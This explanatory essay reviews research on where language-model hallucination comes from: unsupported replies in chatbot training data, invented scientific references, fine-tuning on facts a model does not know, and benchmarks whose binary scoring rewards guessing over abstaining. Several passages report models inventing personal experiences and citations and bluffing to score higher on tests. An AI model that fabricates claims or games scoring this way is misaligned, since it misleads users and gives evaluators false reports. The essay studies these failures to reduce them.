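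False training text may also damage more than a model's factual answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. They tested both the models' factual answers and their decisions in a card game that depends on knowing capital cities. After the false training, the models still answered direct questions about some facts correctly, but their decisions leaned towards the false answer. Training on a truthful correction restored the factual answers but not the decisions. A test of direct questions, like TruthfulQA, would miss this effect.

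All of these experiments concern falsehoods in the text or associations that the text makes too strong. Repeating a myth is not fabrication in the narrow sense. Text could teach a model to invent claims only if it contained specific claims whose basis was unavailable to the model.

### Answers that go beyond their source

Some datasets for training chatbots contain many such claims. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited three of them, called Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. All three consist of conversations between paid online workers. Before replying, a worker receives a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and is supposed to draw on it. Developers fine-tune models on the replies to teach them to base their conversation on a document. The datasets contain about 83,000, 78,000 and 292,000 training replies respectively.

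Two annotators trained in linguistics labelled 200 replies from each dataset, and their labels agreed closely. They counted a reply as a hallucination if the passage didn't support it, even if it was true, and as a partial hallucination if the passage supported only some of it. Other labels covered fully supported replies, vague ones such as "Sounds good", and "uncooperative" ones, which stuck to the passage but ignored the conversation. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same annotators labelled 200 replies from each.

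| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the dataset) | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

*Share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the passage.*

More than 60% of the human replies in each dataset went beyond the passage. In a larger round, four non-expert workers labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found that 74.4% did so.

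The hallucinations counted here include more than false statements. Between 51% and 62% of those in the human replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. For example, one worker who had received a passage about science fiction recommended the television series *Fringe*, calling it "Incredibly well written". That is a reasonable thing for a person to write, but it counts as a hallucination.

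Claims about personal experience are less reasonable from a language model than from a person. When a fine-tuned GPT-2 was given a definition of cinematography and asked what it thought of the subject, it replied that it was in school for it and had been doing photography for over 15 years. A worker who wrote this might have been describing their own life, but GPT-2 had learned to produce that sort of reply without having had the experiences it described.

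Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models both reproduced and amplified hallucination. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2, which exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 percentage points on every dataset. With samples of 200, a gap of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance, so DoHA clearly amplified hallucination only on TopicalChat. If the larger round's 74.4% is the right human rate for Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2's excess there falls from 19 points to 7.

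A model need not hallucinate as often as the people who wrote its training data. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained with extra codes that steer it towards objective, well-supported replies, hallucinated much less than those people did on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42% of its replies there were uncooperative, mostly because it copied large parts of the passage. On the other two datasets, it hallucinated about as often as people did.

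The datasets contained a lot of unsupported content, and most of the models fine-tuned on them produced at least as much. But Dziri and colleagues couldn't measure how much the datasets contributed to this, because they didn't train a model on a cleaned version for comparison. (FaithDial, a repaired version of Wizard of Wikipedia, later made that possible.) GPT-2's earlier training may also have contributed, because it included a lot of web text in which people talk about themselves. Dziri and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as errors that compound as a model builds on its own earlier words, but didn't test them.

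### How often people write "I don't know"

Training text may also teach fabrication through what it omits, since people who don't know an answer rarely say so. Suppose a thousand people read a question on a forum. Ten of them know the answer, and five of those post it. Of the 990 who don't know, one writes "no idea" and the others move on. Five of the six replies give an answer, although 99% of the readers don't know it. A model that learns to continue pages like this will give an answer five times out of six.

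I made up these numbers, but the selection is real enough, because people who don't know the answer to a question have little reason to write about it.

 

Measurements of this are scarce and only partly support the argument. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) gives counts for the section of The Pile, a popular pretraining dataset, that comes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times per million in questions. Phrases expressing certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", tend to come from the people asking. So people who answer questions do express doubt, but someone who writes "Maybe it's the router" is still offering an answer. The counts don't cover outright admissions of ignorance, and they come from one part of one dataset, so the scarcity of "I don't know" in training text as a whole is still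 an assumption, though a plausible one.

More admissions of ignorance in the training text might not help much if they are in the wrong places. Classical Chinese texts are full of them, because a courtier would write "This foolish minister does not know" out of politeness. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compares a model trained on Classical Chinese with English and Japanese models, none trained on human feedback. How often each model expressed uncertainty followed the conventions of its training text. None expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The test had only 30 questions in English and 10 in Japanese, so it could have missed a modest difference. But the result fits the earlier point that a model learns how often writers decline to answer, not when it should decline itself.

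### Invented references in scientific papers

Language models now write some of the text that later models will train on, which could create a feedback loop. Scientific references are a good place to look for one, because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they had not found. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. They did not classify individual references as invented.

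The excess rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, or about 12,700 references that month. The widely quoted total of 146,932 for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued to the end of the year. Zhao and colleagues consider this total conservative, because they allowed for misspellings and checked only whether the title exists. They infer the role of language models from the timing and from a moderate correlation (0.44) between a subfield's estimated use of these models and its rate of hallucinated references.

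A *Lancet* study by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, covered in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, found far fewer fabricated references, with 4,046 in papers that PubMed Central added over about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in a single month. The gap may be partly because the *Lancet* team, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), verified only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, and a paper that doesn't exist has no such identifier of its own. The true number is therefore quite uncertain, but the audits consistently show that the rate began to climb in 2024. There was a similar rise in computational linguistics, where *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies 20 papers with invented references at the field's main conferences in 2024 and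 275 in 2025.

Most of these references get through review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85% of the unmatched references were still in the published versions. Google Scholar also lists a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers.

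In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that later models will learn to hallucinate from these papers, but they did not train a model to test this. Developers plausibly train on these collections, which are mostly public, but they may filter out some of the bad references.

The loop can't be how models came to invent references in the first place. Researchers were already documenting invented references from ChatGPT in 2023, before the steep rise in the literature. Nor is it obvious that the loop would make invention much more common. Suppose each invented reference appears only once. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, these references would raise the singleton rate by at most about 0.4 percentage points. (This is only a rough guide, because the theorem that links singletons to errors assumes text without errors.)

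If other authors copy an invented reference, a later model may learn to recite it, just as GPT-3 recited the superstition about mirrors. A model might also learn patterns that invented references share. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references have published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Krestnikov's results suggest that models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones, but in those experiments each false solution competed with a correct one. An invented reference has no correct version, so a model has less basis for rejecting it. One could test the conjecture directly by training the same model on scientific papers with and without the invented references, then asking both versions for citations.

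## Does fine-tuning on facts a model does not know teach it to invent?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, hypothesized in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate even when all the answers in the examples are true. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers off the graph. Suppose an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains this fact, the model only learns to report it. But if another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer with no fact behind it. Examples that say "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered teach it to withhold answers it could have given.

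Whether an example does harm therefore depends on what the model already knows. *Solo* came out in 2018, so a model trained on text from 2015 can't know the title, while a model trained on text from 2023 almost certainly does. The annotator usually can't tell what the model knows. The same problem arises when one model writes the examples for another, as in Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that a small model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because it would imitate answers based on facts it never stored. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, raised the same concern about learning from demonstrations.

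### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Testing the hypothesis requires finding out what a model knows before fine-tuning it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google base model. They took questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model each one with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded one answer built from the model's most probable words and 16 drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

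| Category | What the model did | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer was right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only randomly drawn answers were ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
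| Unknown | All 170 answers were wrong | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label seems accurate. Even after fine-tuning, no model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 6,142 examples but varied the share of Unknown ones from 0 to 100%. They tested the models on questions whose answers were not in the training examples. If accuracy on these fell, the models were failing at questions they could have answered from what they already knew.

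The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. By the fiftieth pass, the model could reproduce every example, but its test accuracy had fallen. The fall was larger when more of the examples were Unknown, and reached 14 points. Models trained for just as long on the known examples alone lost very little accuracy.

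A simple equation fits these results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. If a model learns all its examples, replacing a tenth of them with Unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

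HighlyKnown test questions are those the base model got right with all ten prompts. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of them correctly at its best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained on HighlyKnown examples for 50 passes still answered 98.4% correctly.

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a developer trains on many tasks at once, because each has its own best stopping point. Another remedy is to remove the Unknown examples. Of the rest, training on MaybeKnown examples, whose facts the model has but doesn't produce reliably, gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6% compared with 40.5% for the easier HighlyKnown ones. Most of the gain came on MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%.

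Gekhman and colleagues also kept the Unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". When half the dataset was Unknown questions, this cut wrong answers from 57% of test questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It was right on 61.8% of the questions it did answer, and this accuracy was the same after 50 passes.

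However, the main experiment doesn't quite test Schulman's prediction that a model would learn to make up answers to questions it can't answer, because Gekhman and colleagues measured errors on questions it could answer. Without the "I don't know" labels, their training data contained no examples of declining to answer, so training with no Unknown examples didn't teach a model to abstain any more than training with many did. They also acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between a model that has lost a fact and one that still stores it but gives a different answer.

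They do offer one piece of evidence for a learned habit. Fine-tuning on Unknown examples of the form "Where is X located?" also lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on kinds of question absent from the training data, such as "Who founded Y?". They interpret this as the model learning to answer without using its knowledge, but general damage to the model's stored facts could have the same effect.

### What a model answers when it has nothing to go on

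Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to testing what Schulman proposed, because they look at questions the model can't answer. They argue that during fine-tuning a model can't easily learn each unfamiliar answer separately, but it can still lower its loss by making the best "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that it uses for all of them:

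$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer for training example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best guess that ignores the question is a distribution matching how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will use this distribution whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

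Researchers tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

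They also fine-tuned models on trivia questions, using three sets of labels. When every training question had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. In the third set, "I don't know" appeared just as often, but on randomly chosen questions. That model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So the number of abstentions in the data matters less than whether they fall on questions the model can't answer. The model trained on Classical Chinese had the same problem.

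The same idea worked in reinforcement learning, where Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could never score lower, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earned $2p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 60%. Those models abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

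Relabeling a long answer such as a biography is harder, because the model may know some of the details and not others. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward model, which estimates how accurate a text is. But a reward model can also be given facts it doesn't know. If its training data include true but unfamiliar claims with high scores, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores, even when they are false. To prevent this, they trained a "conservative" reward model on texts written by the base model it was built from. That base model mostly gets unfamiliar facts wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on texts from GPT-3.5, which knows more than the base model.

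| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

An automated fact-checker had scored the training texts for both reward models, so the important difference was whose knowledge the texts reflected. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model with ordinary fine-tuning produced a made-up premise about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets. "Short films" was still wrong, but the answer contained much less invention.

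These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning sets what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but weaker evidence that true but unfamiliar answers cause fabrication. Kang and colleagues changed the labels on the unfamiliar trivia questions but didn't compare this with leaving those questions out. A model fine-tuned only on familiar questions would also never have seen an example of declining, and might make up just as many answers. If so, the lack of such examples would be more to blame than the unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar, whereas a model has partial knowledge about many real ones.

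### Facts and false confidence appear together

Invented answers can appear during pretraining, so fine-tuning can't be their only source. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six other details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The test biographies used new wordings, so a model couldn't do well just by memorizing sentences.

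The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each detail was in the whole population, such as how many people came from Shanghai. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible for a model that knew these frequencies but nothing about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. The models began to connect particular names with particular details only after the plateau.

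Zucchet and colleagues then tested the models on people who were not in the training data. As the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about these strangers. A model that knows nothing about a person should rely on the frequencies of the whole population. The models were still less confident about strangers than about the people they had learned. They had not been fine-tuned to answer questions. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that, in current language models, hallucination may be a counterpart of accurate recall.

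This error also differs from the one in the theorems of Kalai and colleagues, because these models are miscalibrated and put too much probability on particular wrong details.

Zucchet and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on a new group of people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of their knowledge of the original group and gained very little about the new one. The loss was greater when there were more new people. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this loss. Stopping early helped with PaLM 2-S but would not have helped here, perhaps because these models were much smaller and the new data contained only people they had not been trained on.

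The researchers looked inside the models to find the cause. Attention layers, which move information between words, hardly changed during fine-tuning, and a toy network with no attention layers showed the same pattern of forgetting. The researchers conclude that the new facts mainly corrupted associations in the feed-forward layers, the part of a transformer that appears to store many of its facts.

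### A habit of guessing or damaged memory

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later compared these explanations experimentally in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, then tested the models on other HighlyKnown questions. The smallest model's accuracy on these test questions rose to 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The other models followed the same pattern. Without the Unknown examples, accuracy stayed high.

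They then froze parts of the smallest model to see which layers were responsible.

| What fine-tuning could change | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with no Unknown examples | None given | 95.8% |

The model in which only the attention layers were trained received the same 8,000 Unknown examples, so it had just as much practice at answering questions without the facts. But it failed to store the answers, and it kept nearly all its existing knowledge. On Kang and colleagues' account, a model that can't fit its unfamiliar examples should be the one that learns to guess blindly. So the damage seems to come from storing new facts, not from practice at answering without them.

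In another test, Kaplan and colleagues taught models facts about invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and such errors increased sharply with the number of realistic names. The codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. Both kinds of name should have caused errors if the problem were a habit of answering without knowledge or a lack of room in the model. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact mainly interferes with stored facts whose internal representations overlap with its own.

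*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work by Sun and colleagues, who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Interference could therefore lead the model to make a specific false claim, by giving the new answer where it doesn't belong.

The test with codes is limited because the codes look so unlike real names that a model could learn to guess about codes without starting to guess about cities. Like the earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues, it also measures only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. It therefore explains well why fine-tuning makes models worse at those questions, but it doesn't conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding about questions that models can't answer. The evidence supports both explanations, for different errors.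 Damage to stored facts accounts for most of the lost accuracy, and learned response patterns determine whether a model guesses or abstains when it lacks the answer.

"Damage" may also be too strong a word for some of the losses, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is gone, as Hu and colleagues found with their questions about pairs of scientists.

New facts don't have to cause these losses. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one pass on known questions, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on both known and Unknown examples with the loss

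$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the training examples. The added term penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out known questions fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts, within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. This result also counts against the idea that a model can't store an unfamiliar answer without losing others, although the penalty could be suppressing a tendency to guess as well as protecting the facts.

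### From small experiments to current models

These experiments used models that are small or old by 2026 standards. The pattern held from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger models but doesn't show how strong the effect would be there. A larger model has usually learned more facts in pretraining, so fewer examples in a given dataset would be new to it. But developers may pay experts to write answers on more obscure subjects for such a model, which would again put unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data.

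Normal fine-tuning probably does less damage than these experiments suggest. Often at least half of the examples were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues got their worst results after 50 passes, far more than developers normally use. To get closer to normal practice, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the kind of data that had worried Schulman. Accuracy on known facts fell modestly, ending 2.6 points below where the model had started and 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. Self-distillation avoided this loss, with accuracy ending about 3 points above the starting level, and an automated judge rated the model's responses slightly higher than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

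Another study, by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024), is closer to the way people use chatbots. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin's team fine-tuned a model either on text a pretrained model had written from memory or on text written with the help of retrieved documents. The model trained on the text with retrieved facts became less factual, although better-sourced examples would normally be expected to help. This supports the idea that fine-tuning data should match what a model knows, but the two sets of text may also have differed in other ways, such as how much detail they gave.

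It is harder to say how far the blind-guess result applies to current chatbots. They go through several stages of post-training, and a later stage could replace behavior learned in an earlier one. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments show that the reward strongly affects whether a model guesses. But the blind-guess result doesn't seem to depend on a model being small, because a model of any size will get some questions it can't answer, and its training has to produce some response to them.

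Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models that were consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining. This shows that developers can match fine-tuning data to what a widely used model knows, but it doesn't show how much fabrication this prevented.

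## Do test scores favour models that guess?

A developer who has matched the fine-tuning examples to what a model knows still has to judge whether the new version is better than the last, usually with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give no credit for an answer such as "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues think this helps explain why fabrication persists even though researchers know many ways to reduce it.

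### Why abstaining is never the best response

Under binary scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and an error or an abstention earns 0. Kalai and colleagues observe that a test-taker who wants the highest expected score should never abstain, whatever they believe about the answer (Observation 1).

The test-taker doesn't know which response the grader will accept, but there are finitely many plausible responses, and the grader will accept at least one of them and never an abstention. If each plausible response had no chance of being right, there would be no chance that any of them was right, but at least one is. So at least one response has some chance of earning the point, which makes its expected score higher than that of "I don't know", which is exactly zero.

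That chance may be tiny. If a model guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about, it will on average score about three points and give about 997 false dates. A model that abstains gives no false dates but scores zero, so it ranks lower.

The preprint from OpenAI points out that even when a model has a search engine, guessing still improves its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful. Some questions also can't be answered by any search, such as when someone was born if they never made their birthday public.

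Observation 1 assumes that some answer other than an abstention is correct, which isn't true of every test. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there is no way to know. The observation is also about an ideal test-taker, so it doesn't prove that any real model behaves like one.

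### What ten popular benchmarks reward

The observation matters only if influential tests use binary scoring. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards that rank models. Nine give no credit for abstaining. They include multiple-choice exams in advanced subjects (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), competition maths (MATH and Omni-MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

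The exception is WildBench, which uses real conversations with chatbots. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" therefore gets some credit, but possibly less than an answer that contains a fabrication.

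Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct, even in maths, which gives bluffing a further advantage.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. But calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that answered every question wrongly, and stated 0% confidence each time, would have a calibration error of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%.

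Ten benchmarks is a small sample. HELM, the source of one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". Most of the ten also don't test factual recall. A failed guess is a software patch that doesn't work on SWE-bench and a wrong multiple-choice answer on GPQA. The review can't establish whether a model that has learned to guess on such tests is more likely to invent a citation.

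### The same knowledge, a different willingness to answer

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is more relevant to fabrication. One example is which years a particular member of the Santa Anna family was vice president. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to give their best guess when unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
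|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, a leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5-mini, though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. This suggests that o4-mini, the older model, led on the plain questions because it answered more often, not because it had greater knowledge. The instruction made almost no difference to o4-mini because it was already guessing.

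Without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. The instruction made it answer about another 62% of the questions, which raised right answers by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. If its answers to the questions it had already attempted stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, which suggests that it had a usable signal of which ones those were.

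The exact rates depend on how the test is run, but figures that OpenAI published earlier show the same pattern. The reasoning version of GPT-5-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

### From scores to released models

Binary scoring causes fabrication in a chatbot only if the tests favour guessing, developers use the results to choose data, methods and models, and those choices produce models that guess more than they otherwise would.

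The evidence is strongest for the first step. Observation 1 proves it for an ideal test-taker, the review finds binary scoring in nine of ten benchmarks, and SimpleQA gives an example where accuracy ranks real models in the wrong order.

The second step, that developers choose models by these scores, is supported mostly by argument rather than direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the ten benchmarks. Companies that advertise these scores probably also consider them during development, but publishing the scores doesn't show that they use them to choose between models.

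They also don't measure the third step. A direct test would select one version of a model by accuracy and another by a score that penalises errors, then compare how often the two versions fabricate. The SimpleQA comparison can't show this, because its two models differ in many other ways. It is even weak evidence against the simplest version of the argument, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini although GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test.

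There is better evidence for the weaker claim that reducing fabrication lowers a model's score under binary scoring. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models abstain whenever two of its own answers disagreed. Errors fell, but accuracy also fell for all four models. A developer who adopted this method would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

The OpenAI preprint argues that another hallucination benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because declining to answer would still lower a model's score on nearly every major benchmark, and one extra test can't outweigh the rest. It contrasts this with a chatbot's overuse of the word "Certainly" at the start of its replies. One test is enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on anything else.

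### Putting a price on errors

The usual remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs $L$ points. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

so $t$ is the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. A model that is 40% sure should answer if errors cost nothing, but not if they cost 1 point or 3.

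| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Expected score at 40% confidence | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

For this model, the choice changes at a penalty of two-thirds of a point.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If $t$ is 0.75, the model that is 40% sure averages 0.4 points by answering and gets 0.75 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiments because they find it easier to understand.

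India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The instructions for these exams told students about the penalty, but researchers who penalised language models for errors usually did not mention it in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They want developers to add these rules to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, instead of building separate tests.

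Test questions should state the penalty for wrong answers because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that rarely guesses will score higher than one that often guesses when the penalty is large, and lower when it is small, so the ranking depends on a number that developers will argue about. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

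Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models in February 2026. The shares of wrong and missing answers below follow from their reported scores by subtraction. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
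|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points lower than GPT-5 on the plain questions, but only 4 points lower when both had to guess. Most of the 12-point gap therefore came from how often each model answered rather than how many questions it could answer correctly.

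Every model's net score improved once the question stated the penalty. The models' knowledge hadn't changed, so they could evidently use this information. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

The open rubric also changed which version of each model scored higher. Abstaining when two answers disagreed lowered accuracy on the plain questions but raised the score at every stated penalty above zero.

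### Objections

Users hardly ever tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and list it as an advantage of ordinary tests. They reply that stating the required confidence in a test lets a model treat it as an exam. Students guess more in exams than in everyday life, and a model that can tell the two apart needn't guess as much in ordinary conversations.

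This reply is only partly convincing. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold of 75% and still guess freely when no threshold is stated. Tests without a stated threshold could check for this if they matched the penalty to the seriousness of the error. A wrong capacity limit for a lift, for example, would lose more marks than a made-up acronym. But someone would then have to decide how serious each error is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid.

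Another worry is that models may be poor judges of their own confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, most models had calibration errors above 70% at the time of the review. But an open rubric doesn't require a model to state a probability. It scores only whether the model answers or abstains, which an auditor can check by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration in their OpenAI preprint, and it avoids awkward replies such as being "1/365 certain" of a birthday. The model still needs some internal sense of how likely it is to be right, and the negative scores at the higher penalties suggest that current models judge this poorly. Kalai and colleagues would count that weakness as a reason to use such tests, because a plain accuracy score hides it.

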